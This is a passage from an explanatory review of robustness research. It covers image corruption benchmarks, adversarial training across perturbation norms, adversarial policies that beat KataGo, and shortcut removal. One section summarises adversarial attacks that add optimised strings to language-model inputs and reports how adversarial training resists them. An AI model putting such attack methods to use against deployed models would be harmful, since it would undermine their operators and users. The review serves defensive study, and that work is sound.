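2. Apply a test distortion to 100 pictures and average how much it changes the summary.
3. Do the same for 100,000 sampled alterations from the training procedure.
4. Find the alteration whose average change is closest to that of the test distortion. The gap between the two is the *minimal sample distance*.

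In symbols, let h(x) be the summary of picture x. An alteration t has the features f(t), the average of h(t(x)) − h(x) over the pictures. The distance from a set of training alterations A to a test distortion c is

distance(A, c) = the smallest value of ‖f(a) − f(c)‖ for any a in A,

where f(c) is averaged over many random versions of the distortion.

It makes sense to use the closest alteration rather than the average one because a network can learn from a few relevant examples. When the researchers trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which scatters stray pixels over the picture, errors on impulse noise stayed low until the mixture contained almost no impulse noise.

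The measure predicted errors well. The researchers tested all 512 combinations of nine simple alterations on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6 (1 is perfect agreement) for 12 of 15 test distortions, but not for brightness.

They then looked for distortions that existing training methods might not cover. They built 30 new ones and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark. They set the strength of the new distortions so that a network with ordinary training made about as many errors on them as on the standard ones. The table shows error rates in percent. The last column divides each method's improvement on the dissimilar distortions by its improvement on the standard ones, both relative to ordinary training.

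| Training method | Standard distortions | Dissimilar distortions | Share of improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 0.65 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 | 0.33 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 0.60 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 0.13 |
| ANT | 48.8 | 53.9 | 0.41 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 0.58 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 0.55 |

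Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of a picture, lost most of its advantage. AugMix, which blends several simple alterations, kept more than half of its own. The results in the last three rows are less certain because those networks came pretrained, with different training settings from the ordinary network.

Even these shares overstate how well some of the methods handle new distortions. About three quarters of Patch Gaussian's remaining improvement came from one distortion, blue sample noise, which is much like the impulse noise in the old benchmark, although the distance measure placed it far away. Excluding blue sample noise and a checkerboard pattern, the error rate was 57.2% for Patch Gaussian and 57.3% for AutoAugment, against 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix was still clearly better, at 54.3%.

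Training on some distortions could also make classifiers worse at handling others. In the CIFAR-10 version of the test, training with Patch Gaussian raised the error rate on one dissimilar distortion from 42.9% to 59.5%.

Mintun and colleagues also tested five strong networks that did not rely mainly on altered training pictures. These did about as well on the new distortions as on the old ones, or better, so the new distortions were not simply harder.

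Similarity here means similarity in a network's internal features, which may differ from what people see. This could explain why, in the 2018 experiments, training on one kind of noise helped so little with another that looks much the same to people, but neither study measured how similar the two are in a network's features.

### What larger models changed

Many vision models are now trained on huge collections of web images. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION, and easily found images with the noise, blur, weather effects and compression damage used in ImageNet-C. A high score on ImageNet-C may therefore reflect training on these distortions rather than an ability to handle unfamiliar ones. For these models, image research has largely lost its advantage over language research.

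The researchers responded with six artificial distortions that seldom appear on the web. One rebuilds a picture from small tiles of other pictures, and another cuts it into bent vertical lines. The new test pictures were about 70 from LAION on a common measure of the distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Models that did similarly well on older benchmarks differed much more on this one.

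Yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers on these distortions, whereas in 2018 people were clearly ahead on most distortions. Poor performance on unfamiliar distortions is therefore not a permanent weakness of neural networks.

This progress doesn't show that training on one distortion protects against another, because the study compared finished models rather than training them on some distortions and holding back others. Larger models, more varied pictures and better training could all have contributed. Li and colleagues give good reason to expect more from current models than from those of 2018, but the older experiments test transfer more directly.

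### Deliberate attacks

The distortions so far were random. An *adversarial attack* instead searches for a change to the picture that makes a particular network misclassify it. *Adversarial training* runs such an attack on each batch of training pictures and teaches the network to label the altered pictures correctly.

An attack needs a limit, called the *perturbation budget*, or it could replace a picture of a dog with one of a cat. A picture is a list of numbers, with three colour values for each pixel, and there are several ways to measure how much the list has changed. The *L-infinity norm* is the largest change to any single number. The *L2 norm* is the straight-line distance between the original and changed lists, found by squaring every change, adding the squares and taking the square root. The *L1 norm* adds up the sizes of all the changes.

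| Change to the picture | L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One value changes by 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 values change by 1 each | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |

An L-infinity budget of 4 allows a faint change across the whole picture but not a single bright dot, while an L1 budget of 100 would allow the dot but not most faint changes across the whole picture.

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, each against one type of attack at one budget. They then tested every copy against 32 attacks. These were of five types, each at six or seven budgets: one for each of the three norms, one that alters the compressed JPEG version of the picture, and an elastic attack that warps the picture.

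Training against strong elastic attacks raised accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against all others. If the researchers had tested each attack at only one strength, poor transfer might simply have meant that they had made the new attack too strong. But accuracy fell across the other attack types, so an unlucky choice of strength cannot explain the harm.

L2 training transferred better than L-infinity training, the most common kind. L2-trained classifiers were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks but more accurate against every other type.

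### ImageNet-UA, a test with unforeseen attacks

Researchers later turned this approach into a benchmark called ImageNet-UA ("unforeseen adversaries"). *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first version, which used six attacks that defenders were not supposed to train on: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and a patterned noise called Gabor. Each score is the model's accuracy under an attack, as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by adversarial training against that attack. This makes attacks of different strength easier to compare, so a rough transfer ratio is meaningful. The ratios below use the ordinarily trained network as the control.

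| Training attack and budget | Accuracy with no attack | Score on training attack | Average score on unforeseen attacks | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 (L-infinity), 17.2 (L2) | 14.0 | – |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 | 0.44 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 | 0.29 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 | 0.22 |
| L2, 600 | 84.7% | 71.6 | 40.0 | 0.48 |
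| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 | 0.51 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3% | 87.7 | 50.5 | 0.52 |

Raising the L-infinity budget from 4 to 16 improved the score on the training attack by 17 points but lowered the average on unforeseen attacks by almost 5. A developer who tested only against L-infinity attacks would have chosen the network that did worse on unforeseen ones. L2 training didn't have this drawback within the range tested.

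L2 training also helped against every unforeseen attack except fog. Some of these attacks, such as elastic warping and snow, seem very unlike a small change to the pixel values, so training sometimes helps even against distortions that don't resemble the training attack. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice the computing power of L2 training alone and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

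Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues then expanded the benchmark to nineteen attacks, eight of which make up the main score. The latest version, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks* (2024), reports plain accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, so its scores are not comparable with those above. The table shows the percentage of pictures that three versions of ResNet-50 classified correctly.

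| Attack | Ordinary training | L-infinity training | L2 training |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood (overlaid rings) | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bars) | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope (overlaid shapes) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Average of the eight | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |
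| No attack | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |

Adversarial training helped against most of the attacks, but the network still had almost no defence against the kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks. The training also lowered accuracy on untouched pictures by at least 20 points. The network trained on L-infinity attacks classified 38.9% of pictures correctly under an L-infinity attack, about four times its average under the unforeseen attacks.

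Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but for these two networks its whole advantage comes from the JPEG attack. On the other seven attacks, L-infinity training averages 10.4% and L2 training averages 10.2%.

The highest average score in the main comparison was 27.7%, achieved by DINOv2, a large vision model from Meta trained on a huge set of unlabelled pictures without adversarial training. A large model trained against L-infinity attacks averaged 25.8%, but it classified only 8.1% of pictures correctly under the kaleidoscope attack, compared with 46.2% for DINOv2. General improvements in vision models have therefore helped against these attacks at least as much as training against a known attack, and methods designed for unforeseen attacks have brought further gains.

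### Can resisting one attack rule out resisting another?

In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) proved that, for a simple classification problem, no classifier can do better than chance on average against both L-infinity and L1 attacks. Poor transfer may therefore not always be due to a lack of the right training examples.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one strong feature, x₀, which equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise. It also has d weak features, each drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1. Here η = α/√d for some constant α, so when d is large, a single weak feature carries almost no information about the label, but all of them together can be used to identify it.

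Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and α is 2, so η is 0.02. If the label is +1, the weak features add up to 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 100. The sign of their sum matches the label about 97.7% of the time.

An L-infinity attack with a budget of 2η, or 0.04, can lower every weak feature by that amount. This moves their average sum from 200 to −200, so the weak features now point to the wrong label, while the strong feature barely changes. An L1 attack with a budget of 2 can turn the strong feature from +1 to −1, but it can move the sum of the weak features by at most 2. A classifier that uses the strong feature therefore resists only the L-infinity attack, and one that uses the weak features resists only the L1 attack.

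Combining the features does not help. Suppose the strong feature points to +1 and the weak features point to −1. Either the true label is +1 and an L-infinity attack changed the weak features, or the true label is −1 and an L1 attack changed the strong one. The two cases produce inputs with exactly the same probabilities, so no classifier can tell them apart, and any answer that is right in one case is wrong in the other. The error rates under the two attacks must therefore add up to at least 100%. Their average is at least 50%, which is no better than always answering +1.

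Tramèr and Boneh proved a similar, slightly weaker result for L-infinity attacks and small rotations or shifts, which can hide the strong feature among the weak ones.

The result holds only if each useful feature can be reversed by at least one of the two attacks within its budget. If the L1 budget were below 1, the strong feature would keep its sign under both attacks, and a classifier that used it would be right with probability p₀ against either. Adding a feature that neither attack could change would also remove the conflict. Real pictures contain many kinds of features, so the proof shows that a trade-off can be unavoidable, not that one exists for every pair of attacks.

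Their experiments on CIFAR-10 show a much milder conflict. An ordinary network scored 0% against both L-infinity and L1 attacks. A network trained on L1 attacks scored 66.2% against them and 53.4% against L-infinity attacks, a transfer ratio of about 0.8. A network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 71.0% against them but only about 19% against L1 attacks, a ratio of about 0.26. Transfer can therefore be strong in one direction and weak in the other, even for a pair that is mutually exclusive in the simple model.

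A developer who knows about two kinds of attack can sometimes train a network to resist both fairly well, even when training against either one gives little protection against the other. Training on rotations and shifts left accuracy against L-infinity attacks at 0%, and L-infinity training raised accuracy against rotations and shifts only from 5.9% to about 9%. But a network trained on both classified 65.7% of pictures correctly when the attacker could choose whichever of the two worked better, roughly 5 points below what separate training could achieve.

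Training a network against both L-infinity noise and rotations or shifts still doesn't fully protect it from an attacker who combines them. When Tramèr and Boneh mixed a smaller rotation or shift with weaker noise, the network's accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0%.

### Ordinary distortions and attacks together

Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, tested random distortions and deliberate attacks in the same experiment. They adjusted six distortions and an L-infinity attack until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by about 10 points, then repeated the comparison on five image datasets. Adversarial training made the networks worse on the six distortions, in some cases doubling the loss of accuracy.

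Some random distortions transferred much better. Training on elastic warping, wavy warping or a large dot covering part of the picture helped against most unseen distortions and against the attack. Training on Gaussian noise, another kind of random pixel noise, helped least. But Gulshad and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Rusak and colleagues in which carefully tuned Gaussian noise did protect against unseen distortions, so the strength of the training noise may matter as well as its type. The gains against the attack are less impressive than they sound, because it lowered accuracy by only 10 points, while the far stronger attacks in ImageNet-UA left an ordinary ResNet-50 with almost no correct answers.

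Despite such exceptions, random distortions and deliberate attacks show much the same pattern. Training on shifted pictures helped with blur, and in the first version of ImageNet-UA, L2 training raised the score against L-infinity attacks from 7.3 to 79.6, about as large a gain as against L2 attacks. Training on one kind of distortion often helped only a little against dissimilar kinds, and it lowered performance in the case of strong elastic training and of Patch Gaussian on one of the new distortions.

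Predicting which kinds will count as similar is harder. Mintun and colleagues could measure similarity for random distortions, with some mistakes, but the experiments on attacks provide no comparable measure. A simple score that is the same in both directions could not predict the results for L1 and L-infinity attacks, because training on L1 protected against L-infinity much better than training on L-infinity protected against L1.

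## What happens when an opponent searches for what training missed?

A model that handles nearly every new distractor can still lose to an opponent who searches for the few that work. In the most detailed example, from the game of Go, researchers beat all three defences they tested, mostly with variations on an attack they already knew.

Suppose that after training, one distractor in 1,000 still misleads a model. A user who meets a distractor by chance will then see a failure 0.1% of the time. An opponent, however, can keep trying. If p is the share of distractors that still work, the chance that at least one of n random tries succeeds is

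1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which comes to 63% after 1,000 tries and over 99% after 5,000.

The transfer ratio uses average failure rates, so it reflects how far training lowers p. Lowering p from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 would prevent 90% of the failures that users meet by chance. But an opponent who tries distractors at random would need only ten times as many tries, and each try may take little effort. Real attackers usually do better than random because they learn from each failure, as in the adaptive attacks on prompt-injection defences. The average also doesn't show how easy the remaining failures are to find.

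### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. The stones are not strictly distractors, because they affect which move is best. But Go is a good test of whether training on known failures protects against others. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best programs are far stronger than people and that an attacker can make only legal moves. A complete defence should therefore be possible in Go if it is possible anywhere.

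KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started with a two-stone advantage and became the first person to beat it in an official game, according to a Korean news report by 천 (2026), *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

Yet three years earlier, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) had beaten KataGo with programs that lose to human amateurs. They trained each program on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The program could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but had no access to the network's parameters.

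The first attacker got KataGo to pass its turn too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games. So they trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it found a different weakness.

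In the second attack, called *cyclic*, the attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game, and it often detects the danger only one move before the capture. A human player can easily avoid this by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

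This attacker won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is more than enough to make KataGo superhuman. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million, which would take over an hour per move on a good home computer. A Go expert on the team learned the attack by studying the games, then used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

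### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix this.

1. **Hand-built positions.** From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its practice games from positions that contained a ring. The share was 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent.
2. **Repeated rounds.** The researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker, trained a new attacker against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself.
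3. **A different architecture.** KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. The researchers trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. It won two of three games against professionals.

The original attacker rarely beat any of the three programs. It won no games against the program trained on hand-built positions, a few percent against the program from the repeated rounds, and 2.5% against the transformer.

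New attackers did much better. The table gives their win rates and, in brackets, the number of positions the defended program examined per move. Training is measured in GPU-days, meaning days of computing on one V100, an older Nvidia chip.

| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training | Defended program's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% (512) | 1,865 | 33,482 |
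| Hand-built positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65% (4,096), 27% (65,536) | 4,476 | 33,482 |
| Hand-built positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 75% (4,096), 56% (65,536) | 3,671 | 41,511 |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 59% (4,096), 42% (65,536) | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Repeated rounds | Cyclic, from a separate run | 81% (512), 4% (4,096) | 1,401 | 28,296 |
| Transformer | Cyclic | 78% (65,536) | 2,632 | 563 |

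Most of these attackers used between 5% and 26% of the computation behind the program they beat. For the defended programs, most of that computation was ordinary Go training, so the percentages do not show how the attack compares with the defence alone. The repeated rounds of defensive training added about 6,600 GPU-days to KataGo's original 21,681, and the separate attacker needed about a fifth as many GPU-days as those rounds added.

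The attackers' computation totals also include the earlier attackers they started from. The attacker that beat the May 2024 program started from a 2023 attacker that had already used 3,378 GPU-days, so it needed only about 290 more. The attacker used against the transformer took nearly five times as much computation in total as the transformer did, but adapting it from the original attacker took only about 410 GPU-days, less than the 563 used for the transformer.

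The repeated rounds also made KataGo somewhat worse at ordinary Go. The undefended version beat the defended one in 66% of games when each searched 4,096 positions per move.

### Why the defences did not cover the whole class

Only the gift attack was clearly different in kind. It gets KataGo to give away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it. All the other new attackers used a ring. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, also describes the separate attacker from the repeated rounds as a new strategy, but that attacker still works by getting KataGo to build a large ring.

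This is a more basic failure than poor transfer to a new category. A ring of another size or with other stones inside it is new content within a familiar category, the second of the four steps of novelty. Nine rounds of ring attacks had not taught the program the general rule that a ring can be captured, which beginners pick up easily. Fixed tests had suggested that training had solved this step, because the program usually beat every earlier attacker.

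One possible reason is that rings seldom occur in ordinary games and can vary in size, in the stones inside them and in the groups around them. Training might teach the program to handle the versions it includes without teaching it a general way to judge whether a ring is safe. An attacker needs to find only one version that the program still misjudges. Tseng and colleagues observed that people found the differences between attacks subtle and found no version much harder to defend against than the others.

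Their transformer result makes convolution an unlikely root cause, and they suspect self-play instead. A program that trains only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so neither side is likely to explore positions that both misjudge.

Later work on Go has not settled the matter. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and trained it on a million human games, with no examples made by an attacker. Starting from positions that already contained a ring, the original cyclic attacker beat a purely convolutional network in 70.4% of games and the mixed network in 23.9%. This suggests a better architecture can help the program judge rings, but the researchers did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked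 fairly safe until they trained a new attacker against it.

KataGo gained official transformer models in July 2026, and its main training run began to switch to them in August. The transformers are stronger than the earlier models, but strength alone is a poor guide to whether an attacker trained against them would fail, since KataGo was already superhuman when it lost to the first cyclic attacks.

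### Attacks on language models of different sizes

A model's size may also protect it. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) studied two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen2.5, with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam. The attacks added a short string of text to the input without changing the right answer, so these strings are true distractors.

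The main attack used the model's internals to improve the string step by step. In each round of adversarial training, the researchers generated 200 new attacks on the current model and trained it on a mixture of attacked and clean examples. On several tasks, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to below 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to reach a given level of resistance, but they used more computation.

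Training against an attack that used up to 64 search steps also made models more resistant to a stronger version that used 128, and resistance improved at similar rates across model sizes. The protection extended to a different, weaker attack that built its string without using the model's internals.

Training on a weaker attack helped much less. In one experiment, Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models on text with random strings added to the end, trying new strings until one fooled the model or the budget ran out. When they then tested the models against the main attack, its success rate against small models fell from above 95% to below 75%, so it was still very effective. Larger models benefited less. The researchers suspect that small models rely on simple signs of an attack, so seeing many odd endings helps them, whereas larger models need practice with more sophisticated attacks.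 They did not test this explanation. Small models also started with almost no resistance, so they had more room to improve.

Moving the string also weakened the protection. After training on strings at the end of the prompt, larger Pythia models kept most of their protection when the string appeared 90% of the way through the prompt, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model size was reliably protected when the string appeared at the beginning. The researchers ran that last test only once per model because of its cost, but the result resembles what Gupta and colleagues found when they moved familiar cues.

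### Can a defence work by making attacks expensive?

A defence that doesn't stop every attack may still be useful if it makes attacks take more effort than they are worth. In one of their definitions of robustness, Tseng and colleagues measure this effort as the least computation needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games.

The Go results support this view. After the repeated rounds, the separate attacker won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096, and further training had stopped helping. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 against the undefended program. Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more computation against a KataGo trained on ring positions, and thought that much more of this training might make attacks computationally impractical.

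A little adversarial training made language models considerably harder to attack. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of the computation spent on pretraining succeeded about half of the time against Pythia models. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining computation, it succeeded less than 10% of the time. But when the defender doubled the adversarial training for a model of fixed size, the attacker needed less than double the computation to keep a 2% success rate. This advantage shrank as models grew, so Howe and colleagues think defence could eventually require less computation than attack if the trend continues well beyond the sizes they tested.

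The effort an attack requires is hard to rely on, partly because nobody can measure the minimum. A successful attack shows that the minimum is no higher than the effort the attacker used, while a failed one shows only that that method failed with that much effort. The effort required can also fall sharply after the first success. The attack on the May 2024 version of KataGo took little compute because it built on an earlier attacker, and a human expert was able to copy several of the new attacks without any computation.

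The effort needed to find an attack is a better argument for a defence when the defender can also respond. Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack took little computation compared with finding it. In their repeated rounds, the attacker used 18 times as much computation as the defender, so faster ways of finding attacks would let developers train on many more of them. A developer who notices attacks quickly and can tolerate a few losses may do well with an incomplete defence. If a single successful attack could do irreversible harm, the developer would need to find the weakness before an attacker does.

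## Why can removing one shortcut strengthen another?

Models often rely on several shortcuts at once, and one shortcut can make up for another's failures. If training removes the shortcut that was compensating, the other may cause more errors, even if the model doesn't rely on it any more than before. Training against a known distractor can therefore make a model worse at handling one that nobody anticipated.

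### How shortcuts get into a model

Training rewards a model for using any feature that predicts the right answer in the training examples, including shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network that was trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer matched shape.

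At least three rules fit the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The training examples cannot show which rule the developer intended. Moving the shapes around would rule out location, but counting pixels would still give the right answer every time.

Training can fail to teach a model to ignore a distractor in two cases. If the distractor always accompanies the same answer, training rewards the model for using it. If the distractor never appears, training has no direct effect on how the model treats it. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature, so a feature that is always zero keeps its initial weight. In a language model, any protection against an unseen distractor has to come indirectly, through pathways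 it shares with distractors seen in training.

### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts a label, either +1 or −1, from a core feature and two shortcuts, A and B. In training, each feature equals the label plus its own random noise. A feature's *precision* is one divided by the variance of its noise, so higher precision means the feature is more reliable. The precision is 1 for the core feature, 4 for A and 2 for B.

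The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and answers +1 if the total is positive. *Least squares* chooses the weights that minimise the average squared difference between this total and the label. Here, that gives

weight = precision ÷ (1 + sum of the precisions).

The precisions add up to 7, so the weights are 1/8 for the core feature, 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B.

The developer then discovers A and randomises it in the training data, so it no longer predicts the label and its weight drops to 0. The remaining precisions add up to 3, which gives weights of 1/4 for the core feature and 1/2 for B.

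Now suppose that B reverses when the model is in use, so it tends towards −1 when the label is +1, while A works as it originally did. The average total for a case labelled +1 is

- 1/8 + 1/2 − 1/4 = +3/8 for the original model
- 1/4 + 0 − 1/2 = −1/4 for the repaired model.

The original model is usually right and the repaired one is usually wrong. If the noise is normally distributed, the models answer these percentages of cases correctly.

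| When the model is in use | Original model | A removed | A and B removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts work | 99.6 | 95.8 | 84.1 |
| A reverses | 35.3 | 95.8 | 84.1 |
| B reverses | 87.2 | 28.2 | 84.1 |
| Both reverse | 2.9 | 28.2 | 84.1 |

Removing A may still have been the right choice. It helps a lot if A is the shortcut that fails, and it raises the lowest figure from 2.9% to 28.2%. But a developer who tested only against changes in A would see a rise from 35.3% to 95.8% and not know how vulnerable the model had become to changes in B.

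### A larger weight or a lost counterweight?

Least squares doubled the weights of both B and the core feature to keep the totals close to +1 and −1. B therefore counts for twice as much as the core feature both before and after the repair, so the increase in its weight did not cause the new failures.

In logistic regression, another common method, the weighted sum of the features is the *log-odds*, the logarithm of the odds that the label is +1. With normal noise, each feature's weight is twice its precision.

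| | Core feature | A | B | Average total for a +1 case when B reverses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 + 8 − 4 = +6 |
| A removed | 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 + 0 − 4 = −2 |

The answer flips even though B's weight stays the same, because A's larger opposing contribution is gone. These weights give the same answers as the least-squares weights on every input.

B can also gain influence in a stronger sense if it overlaps with A. Suppose that B is a copy of A with some extra noise, and its total precision is still 2. While A is available, B adds no information, so its log-odds weight is 0. If the developer randomises A without changing B, B's weight rises to 4, and a model that had not used B now relies on it more than on the core feature.

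"Strengthening" a shortcut can therefore mean two things. To tell them apart, a developer can change B alone and measure how far the model's log-odds move. If they move as far as they did before the repair, the repair has only removed something that was offsetting B. Counting changed answers can't distinguish the two cases, because answers change more often in both.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) proved a general version of the first case for linear models whose shortcuts are independent of one another once the label is known. When such a model answers correctly, removing a shortcut that points the right way makes the answer wrong exactly when that shortcut contributed at least as much as the model's margin. In the example, the margin was 6 and A contributed 8.

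More encouragingly, the proof also shows that worst-case accuracy never falls as training covers more shortcuts. In the worst case, every remaining shortcut misleads, so removing one cannot lower accuracy there. The proof also shows that a developer needs to remove only enough shortcuts for the core feature to outweigh the remaining ones combined. In the example, removing A is not enough because B contributes 4 and the core feature contributes 2. It would be enough if B contributed less than 2.

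The same sum can describe a language model that sorts texts into two classes, even though language models are not linear. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, show that under similar assumptions the model's log-odds split into one part for the relevant content and another for the shortcut. They cancel the shortcut's part by averaging the model's predictions over several versions of a text. For example, if the task is to identify a person's occupation from a biography, the versions can give the person different genders. This method needs no retraining, but someone has to specify the shortcut first.

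### Tests on image classifiers

Alavi tested the theory on networks that learned to tell cats from dogs in pictures with added shortcuts, such as a coloured border or a patch in one corner. One test used eight shortcuts and randomised four of them during training. Accuracy then fell by an average of 42.4 points on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were one or more of the other four. It fell significantly for 11 of the 15 possible combinations of these misleading shortcuts and improved for none.

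The core feature was weak in this test. The networks were not pretrained, and they could classify only about 73% of the pictures from the animal alone. The effect was much smaller for a pretrained network that classified bird photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. Randomising the background lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark lowered accuracy on pictures with only a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Worst-case accuracy still rose from 66.5% to 93.4% when the background was randomised, and to 85.8% when the watermark was.

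Bad training examples can undo some of this benefit. An edit meant to change only a shortcut sometimes changes the right answer as well, and training then penalises the model for using the core feature. When Alavi randomised only the background and 5% of the edits also swapped the bird without changing its label, worst-case accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%. With both shortcuts randomised and 10% bad edits, worst-case accuracy was 96.9%, but it was 85.9% when training also pushed the model to give the same answer before and after each edit. This is a form of consistency training, so developers who use consistency training have particular reason to check that their distractors leave the right answer unchanged.

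The best-known experiments on this problem are older and come from *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022), which named it after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They used a dataset called UrbanCars, where the task is to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and an object typical of one or the other, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background matches the car in 95% of the pictures, and so does the object, independently of the background. Neither matches in only 0.25% of the pictures.

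Li and colleagues compared methods that use labels for one shortcut or for both. One was *GroupDRO*, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) applied to deep networks. It divides the training data into labelled groups, such as city cars on country backgrounds, and minimises the average loss on whichever group is doing worst:

minimise, over models f, the largest value of L(f, g) for any group g.

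Another method discards examples until all groups are the same size. The table gives the percentage of pictures each network classified correctly, calculated from the accuracy gaps in the paper.

| Shortcut labels | Method | Only background misleads | Only object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary training | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Background | GroupDRO | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
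| Background | Equal groups | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Object | GroupDRO | 64.3 | 95.2 | 40.8 |
| Object | Equal groups | 32.9 | 95.6 | 30.7 |
| Background and object | GroupDRO | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
| Background and object | Equal groups | 66.4 | 70.8 | 64.8 |

Equalising the groups by object had the largest side effect. It increased the accuracy lost to a misleading background, relative to accuracy on the training mix, from 15.4 points to 60.2. The network got about a third of the pictures with misleading backgrounds right whether the object suggested the right answer or the wrong one, so a helpful object no longer compensated for the background.

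Li and colleagues tested four methods that use labels for one shortcut, running each method once with each of the two shortcuts labelled. In all eight runs, the unlabelled shortcut did more damage than before, but accuracy rose on pictures where both shortcuts misled, as Alavi's theory predicts. The two shortcuts were independent given the type of car, so the pattern could arise because the labelled shortcut no longer offset the unlabelled one, even if the model gave the unlabelled one no more weight. Li and colleagues did not measure the weights.

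They also tried methods that infer the shortcut from the mistakes of a partly trained network, which would be useful against shortcuts that nobody has listed. These methods mostly found one shortcut at a time. After one pass through the training data, an ordinary network's answers matched the background in 82.6% of test pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. When a method called EIIL used the network from the first pass, it reduced the effect of the background but lowered accuracy with a misleading object from 86.4% to 70.8%. When it used the network from the second pass, it instead lowered accuracy with a misleading background, from 82.3% to 74.0%.

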